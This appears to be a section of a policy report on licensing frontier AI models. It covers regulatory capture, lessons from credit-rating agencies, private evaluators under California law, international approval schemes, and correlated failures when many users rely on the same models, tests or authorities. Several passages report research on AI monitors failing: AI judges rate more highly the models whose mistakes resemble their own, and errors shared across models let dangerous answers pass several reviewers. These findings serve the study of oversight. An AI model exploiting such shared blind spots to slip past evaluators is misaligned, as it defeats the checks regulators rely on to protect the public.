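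### Who shapes the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies might achieve it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine information management. The experts' main fears were that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. The interviews collected opinions from a small group and did not measure influence. Still, the fear of weak or absent regulation is a reason to doubt that incumbents always want high barriers, since a captured licensing authority might just as easily approve everything.

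The industry has since lobbied both for and against regulation. Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, which would make large developers pay for an annual audit but exempt their small rivals. The trade association TechNet opposed California's plan for AI evaluators.

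Ball argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. He expects pressure from other groups too, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers whose work AI threatens. He explains that regulatory capture can happen without corruption, because officials who know less than the firms they regulate tend to defer to them. There is therefore good evidence that incumbents shape the rules, but weaker evidence that they do so to exclude newcomers.

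Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, argues that mandatory testing would cost Anthropic little, because the company already does expensive safety tests under its own policy. It says that start-ups, universities and open-source developers would face heavy new costs, and that Anthropic's past spending on safety would become a market advantage.

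Anthropic's framework, published alongside Amodei's essay, partly answers the critique because its financial thresholds exclude nearly all start-ups and universities. The critique discusses only the essay's computation threshold, so it overstates the burden on them. It is more convincing for a rival with $600 million in AI revenue, which would have to meet much the same demands as Anthropic, and somewhat convincing for large open-weight developers. If officials made Anthropic's current tests the national standard, only its competitors would have to adapt.

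A rule can serve both its author and the public, so these concerns don't make the proposal wrong. But they are a good reason for people with no stake in any developer to write the tests.

### The rating agencies' official list

American regulation of credit ratings shows what can happen when a state approves the evaluators. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized" agency. The SEC immediately put Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch on its list of recognized agencies. Other regulators adopted the list for banks, insurers and funds, so a borrower often needed a rating from a listed agency to sell its bonds.

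The SEC published no formal criteria for joining its list of recognized rating agencies. Its staff mainly considered whether an agency's ratings were already widely used in the market, but investors had little reason to use ratings that did not count for regulatory purposes. Only four more agencies joined the list in the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced it to the original three. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings.

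Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave their highest rating, triple-A, to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. They relied heavily on data from years of rising house prices and greatly underestimated the losses a national fall would cause. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the commission Congress set up to investigate the crash, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Banks had often bought a second rating from Standard & Poor's, but its methods had similar faults, so the second rating added little protection.

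Official recognition does not explain all of this. The agencies also had bad models, and a few banks brought them so much mortgage business that refusing a triple-A was expensive. More competition might have made that problem worse. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, the two larger agencies' corporate bond ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. An open list therefore needs a rule about who chooses and pays the evaluator.

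Congress opened the list of recognised credit rating agencies in 2006 by requiring a formal registration procedure, and by 2008 the list had ten agencies. The three long-established agencies still issue more than 90% of outstanding ratings. A state that begins with a closed list may find that opening it later changes little.

### Licensed private evaluators

Several plans for AI would give private evaluators a similar official role. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Ball credits Hadfield and Clark with the idea that regulation need not be a government monopoly. In his own version, participation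 would be voluntary, and developers that took part would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their users. Anthropic (2026), by contrast, would give developers no immunity for following the rules.

California enacted a milder system in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. A good audit can help a developer in court, but the court does not have to accept it as conclusive.

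| Scheme | Must a developer take part? | Who picks the evaluator? | Legal benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | The developer | Compliance with a legal duty |
| Ball | No | The developer | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse |
| SB 813 | No | The developer | Relevant evidence in court |
| Anthropic | Yes | An assignment system | Compliance, without immunity |

SB 813 lets an evaluator charge market rates to the company it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the result. This stops a company from paying extra for a favourable report, but the company can still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. That threat matters because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator with three clients of equal size could lose a third of its income over one strict report. Issuers of mortgage-backed securities could put the same kind of pressure on rating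 agencies.

The agency will also have to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers have knowledge that officials need, but they will be advising on who is fit to evaluate their own employers. The law lists start-ups among the firms the agency can consult, but does not guarantee them a place in the groups.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the wider auditing trade. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits that the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Unlike designation under SB 813, registration does not require an auditor to prove special expertise in AI risk, so the list should be easier to join. The law's treatment of accountants and its fees could still favour established firms. Licensed accountants, who already answer to their own state board, can avoid some of the reporting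 and independence rules, which may help large accounting firms compete against specialists who know more about frontier models. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that running an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to raise $5 million and only 20 auditors registered, each would pay $250,000.

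The rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier draft barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired by the company later has a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic's framework does more against evaluator shopping, in which a developer looks for the most lenient evaluator. It proposes a system to rate evaluators and assign them to developers, The Decoder reports. A strict evaluator would then not lose work because a developer disliked its last report. The framework also suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund, so that none depends on a single developer. The US Senate voted for a similar assignment system for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never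 adopted the system.

Assignment also has a weakness, because somebody has to rate the evaluators. If ratings depend on past assignments, a new evaluator needs assignments to earn a rating and a rating to get assignments. New credit rating agencies faced the same kind of circle after 1975. The authority could reserve some assignments for newcomers and pair them with experienced evaluators. It could also test evaluators by giving them models with known faults and counting how many of the faults they find, which would reward skill over reputation.

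Building such a system will take time. Business groups that opposed AB 1405, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the current AI auditing market "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but if they are right, the first auditors to gain official recognition may keep their lead for decades.

### One international approval or one international list

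An international regime would help small developers if it replaced many applications with one. Suppose a developer wants to sell in ten countries and each approval costs $2 million. The total of $20 million is twice the annual revenue of a firm that earns $10 million. A single international approval at $4 million would still be expensive for that firm, but far more manageable. A firm with annual revenue of $10 billion would also save $16 million, but that is only 0.16% of its revenue.

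A global list of approved developers could easily cancel that benefit. If ten governments must all agree to add a firm, and each independently has a one in ten chance of objecting, a newcomer has only about a 35% chance of approval. Governments with an approved domestic firm would have an extra reason to object. The system would be fairer if it judged models against published tests, let a majority admit new firms, and made approved firms reapply every few years under the same criteria.

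Lancieri and colleagues think like-minded states may form clubs with common rules. A start-up inside such a club would gain access to several markets at once, but one outside might find them all closed, when without the club it could have entered them one by one.

Recognising evaluators across borders seems more promising than keeping a common list of developers. If country B accepts reports from evaluators licensed in country A, a small evaluator can find more clients and depend less on each. B would still have to check the quality of A's licensing. It should also keep some evaluators of its own, because if every country relied on the same two or three firms, those firms would hold the position that credit rating agencies once held, on a larger scale.

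## Whether common approval makes failures coincide

Countries that rely on the same evaluators will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Authorization could produce such correlated failures in three ways:

- **Shared models.** Authorities approve only a few models, so hospitals, banks and ministries everywhere depend on the same ones and run into the same flaws.
- **Shared tests.** Several authorities use the same tests, so a danger that one of them misses gets past the others too.
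- **Shared orders.** One authority withdraws a model, and every user loses it at once.

### When everyone uses the same few models

If ten hospitals each use a different AI model to check prescriptions, and each model independently has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one hospital has a failure and almost no chance that all ten do. If all ten use Kestrel, and it has the same failure rate, the chance of any failure falls to 1%, but a failure affects every hospital. The average number of affected hospitals is the same either way. The shared model is worse if hospitals need to take each other's patients in an emergency, but it could still be the better choice if it is much more reliable than the alternatives.

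Computer scientists call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can do harm even without a sudden shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next candidate on the same list, which may contain mistakes. If it made its own ranking, it would assess the remaining candidates independently.

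A shared hiring algorithm can be accurate enough that each of two firms does better by using it, whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people overall if both relied on their own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this under two conditions that common models of ranking satisfy.

This result depends on firms competing for the same candidates, so it doesn't apply to hospitals that check prescriptions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the greatest possible loss in a different hiring model and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The sudden shock that hits everyone is the bigger worry for authorization.

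### How similar models' mistakes are

Having an authority approve five models from five companies helps only if the models fail on different occasions. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same answer to questions both got wrong.

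When two models both answered wrongly on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each of 20 employers interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer interviewed the applicants rated highest by a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Part of this gap is reasonable, because all the employers were filling the same job and some applicants were probably unsuitable.

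*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a more careful measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes.

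The main challenge to both studies comes from *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). Models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both tend to fail the hardest questions in an exam. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess similarity between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

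However, this correction can hide real similarity. Researchers judge a question's difficulty by how many models fail it, so a question in a blind spot that all the models share will look hard. When Jo and colleagues compared OpenAI's models only with each other, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity appeared only after other companies' models joined the comparison. On HELM, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether models failed together because the questions were hard or because the models shared blind spots. On Hugging Face, which has a wider variety of models, some similarity remained and seemed to follow the models' common origins.

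If Kestrel and its rival both miss the same rare drug interaction, the rival doesn't help a hospital that wants a backup, whatever caused the shared error. But the cause affects what an authority should do. A new supplier with different training data might avoid an error that the others learned from the same source, but probably not one that occurs because the problem is too hard for any current model.

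Other results are mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Surprising outcomes raise the models' figure because they make most forecasters wrong in the same direction. All three models are also now old. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with more reassuring results. The models were similar, but people were rarely rejected by all of them.

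Flaws in the tests can also look like shared flaws in the models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest shared pattern among 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model.

### Whether approval causes the similarity

The American models in these studies became similar without any licensing law. Spiro suggests three possible causes: developers train on much of the same internet text, they use similar methods to make models helpful, and their models share a basic architecture. He did not try to separate the effects of these causes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates and found that they erred on the same questions in the same direction. Models from the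 same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. Similar training text could explain the shared errors, but so could the questions themselves or mistakes in the answer key.

Approval could still make failures coincide more often by leaving fewer suppliers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier support for the "component sharing hypothesis", the idea that systems built on the same base model or data tend to fail together. If the cost of a licence drives small developers out, more products will depend on the same few base models.

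We can estimate the size of this effect from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 configurations of AI judges to check labels for online shopping. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. A group of *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r* is equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Five judges from five families are therefore equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges, and five from a single family to about 1.6.

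On these figures, most of the loss of independence comes from similarity between different suppliers, which reduces five judges to the equivalent of 2.1 independent ones. Relying on one supplier removes only another half a judge. The figures concern product labels, which are very different from biological weapons, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Using one model everywhere is worse still. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

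Approval could also make models more alike by giving developers a common target. If every developer has to pass the same refusal test, they will train their models to refuse similar requests and may leave the same gaps. But an authority that finds a gap in one model can make every developer check for it. Approval is therefore probably not the main cause of similarity. Its overall effect depends on how many developers it keeps out and how much the authority learns from its tests.

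### Five authorities and one dangerous model

Authorities can make correlated mistakes too. Suppose five authorities review Kestrel, and each has a one in ten chance of approving it if it is dangerous and the same chance of refusing it if it is safe. The table compares authorities that judge independently with authorities that all share one judgement half the time, perhaps because they rely on the same test.

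| Who must approve | Dangerous model approved, independent | Dangerous model approved, half shared | Safe model refused, independent | Safe model refused, half shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single authority | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 25% | 0.001% | 5% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 5.4% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5% | 41% | 25% |

If five authorities judge Kestrel independently and any one approval is enough, it has a 41% chance of release, as in the earlier example of countries that accept one another's approvals, because all five refuse it only 59% of the time. If all five must approve, the chance of a false approval is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 0.001%. If the authorities share a single judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, each chance is the average of its figure above and a single authority's 10% error rate,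 which is about 25% if any approval is enough and 5% if all must approve.

The 41% is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the member who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens. If each of *N* members has a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere, and one does so even though the other nineteen decide against it.

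The unilateralist's curse applies to frontier models when countries accept each other's approvals without safeguards. It also applies to published weights, even if the countries have no agreement, because one country's permission is enough to make the weights available everywhere.

Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member can block a good action. In their model with five members, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result. They also show that when members cannot hold a vote, each can reduce the harm by being more cautious the more people are able to act. An authority whose approval opens five markets should therefore demand stronger evidence than one whose approval opens only its own.

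*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without wide consent have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that important progress often came from dissidents, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember such successes more easily than failures. The objection has some force for a model kept on its developer's servers, because an authority can reverse a mistaken approval, but it is weak for published weights, which nobody can take back.

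Where any one approval is enough, common tests therefore reduce the danger from jurisdiction shopping, because a developer gains less by trying all five authorities if they judge alike. Where all five must agree, common tests make a false approval 5,000 times as likely. States that accept the many false refusals of a unanimous system in order to make a dangerous approval almost impossible would not get that protection if the authorities used common tests.

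This calculation assumes that common tests are no better than national ones. If five countries pooled their experts and cut the error rate from 10% to 2%, they would approve a dangerous model only 2% of the time, even if they always reached the same decision, compared with 5% in the table. One excellent test can be safer than several poor ones whose errors partly overlap, but five independent reviews would still be much safer if all five had to approve the model.

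### How often reviewers share a mistake

Sharing a judgement half the time corresponds to an error correlation of 0.5. No comparable figure exists for government testers, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for AI models that judge text. Nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

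All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, about as often as its best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. The Gradient Institute (2026), an Australian research organisation, similarly warns that agreement between checkers can look like proof that they are right when it comes from a weakness they share.

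Officials in Ottawa and Seoul differ more than two language models do, so their errors may be less correlated. But authorities also use AI to grade test answers, as the international network of government testers has done. According to Kim and colleagues, an AI judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gave a small Qwen model 71% and Meta's larger Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. If five authorities used the same AI grader, all five could pass the same dangerous answer.

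### One order that reaches every user

A correlated failure can occur even when a model works properly, because its users can all lose access at once. After the American directive of June 2026, Anthropic's ordinary customers had no access to Fable 5 for at least 18 days, whether or not they posed any risk.

A single worldwide authority makes such a loss more likely to hit everyone at once. If it has a one in ten chance of withdrawing Kestrel by mistake in a given year, there is a one in ten chance that all users lose it together. If five independent authorities each control a fifth of the market and make mistakes equally often, each user still has a one in ten chance of losing Kestrel, but the chance that all five markets lose it in a given year is 0.001%.

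When the danger is real, a worldwide order has the advantage that it can stop every user of a hosted model at once. If five authorities decide separately and each independently has a one in ten chance of failing to act, there is a 41% chance that Kestrel stays on sale in at least one market, where an attacker can still use it to harm people in the other four. The power to remove a model everywhere is therefore useful in a real emergency but harmful in a false alarm, and officials may not know which they face when they have to decide.

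The damage also depends on whether other suppliers can serve the affected users. Suppose Kestrel serves 60% of demand, four rivals serve 10% each, and each rival can expand by a fifth. If Kestrel disappears, the rivals can take on another 8%, so 52% of demand goes unmet. If five suppliers with the same proportion of spare capacity each serve 20%, losing one leaves 4% unmet. A licensing regime that favours one large developer therefore makes any order to withdraw that developer's models more harmful.

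Even in a balanced market, an authority may withdraw several models at once if they share a weakness. If it withdraws Kestrel because of a jailbreak that also works on Kestrel's rivals, it has to either withdraw the rivals too or explain why it treats the same weakness differently. If it withdraws them all, users would lose both their first choice and their backup.

### Remedies and their limits

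Authorities that use different test suites are less likely to make the same mistake. If the five authorities shared a judgement a fifth of the time instead of half, the chance of a false approval would fall from 5.4% to 2.7% under a majority rule, and from 5% to 2% if all five had to approve. But it would rise from 25% to 35% if one approval were enough. Authorities should therefore vary their tests only if each can refuse the model in its own market, or if they decide together by majority.

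Two differently named test suites can share a flaw, for instance if both draw on the same public questions. States could check for shared flaws by giving authorities models with planted faults, as they might do with private evaluators, and comparing which faults each authority missed. They could also agree on a common core of tests and let each authority add its own secret tests. The core would make results comparable, and the secret tests might detect faults that the core missed.

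A second review helps in a similar way. If two independent reviewers must both approve, and each errs one time in ten, the chance of a false approval falls from 10% to 1%, while the chance of a false refusal rises from 10% to 19%. If they rely on a single shared judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, the chance of a false approval is 5.5% and that of a false refusal is 14.5%. The second reviewer should start from the AI model rather than the first reviewer's report. Foreign regulators who relied on American descriptions of the Boeing 737 MAX missed its dangerous software, and banks that bought a second credit rating before 2008 got one with similar faults.

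Adding more reviewers of the same kind would achieve little. In Kohli's panel, the first five judges supplied 90% of the independent information, and better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. An authority with money for more reviews would probably do better to hire one team with very different methods than four more teams that run automated questions. The one team could be biologists who work through a dangerous task with the model.

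Approving several suppliers protects users when one company's model fails or an authority withdraws it, but protects them less against errors that companies share. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a way to identify suppliers whose models really differ in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with ordinary software, alone and in pairs. If two answers compressed together take up little more space than one, they share many patterns.

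Tieman and Markou then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Shared failures beyond those expected by chance were about half as common among the most different pairs as among the most similar. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not reveal this difference. The relationship was modest overall, and it doesn't show that making models more different would make them fail separately. Still, an authority could use such a measure when advising a hospital on which backup to buy.

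An authority that insisted on variety might have to recommend less accurate models, because the most accurate ones tend to make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues call it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. A somewhat weaker backup could still be worth having in a hospital if it catches errors that the main model misses.

Staged withdrawal limits the damage from a mistaken order. The authority could first stop new accounts and block the dangerous function, then remove general access after a few days, and give hospitals and other vetted users longer to switch. The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 in stages, starting with vetted users, but had withdrawn it all at once. Delay gives an attacker more time, so an authority would still need the power to cut everyone off immediately during an attack. The authority could write the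 stages into each approval, so that a hospital knows before it buys Kestrel how much warning it will normally get and can practise switching to its backup.
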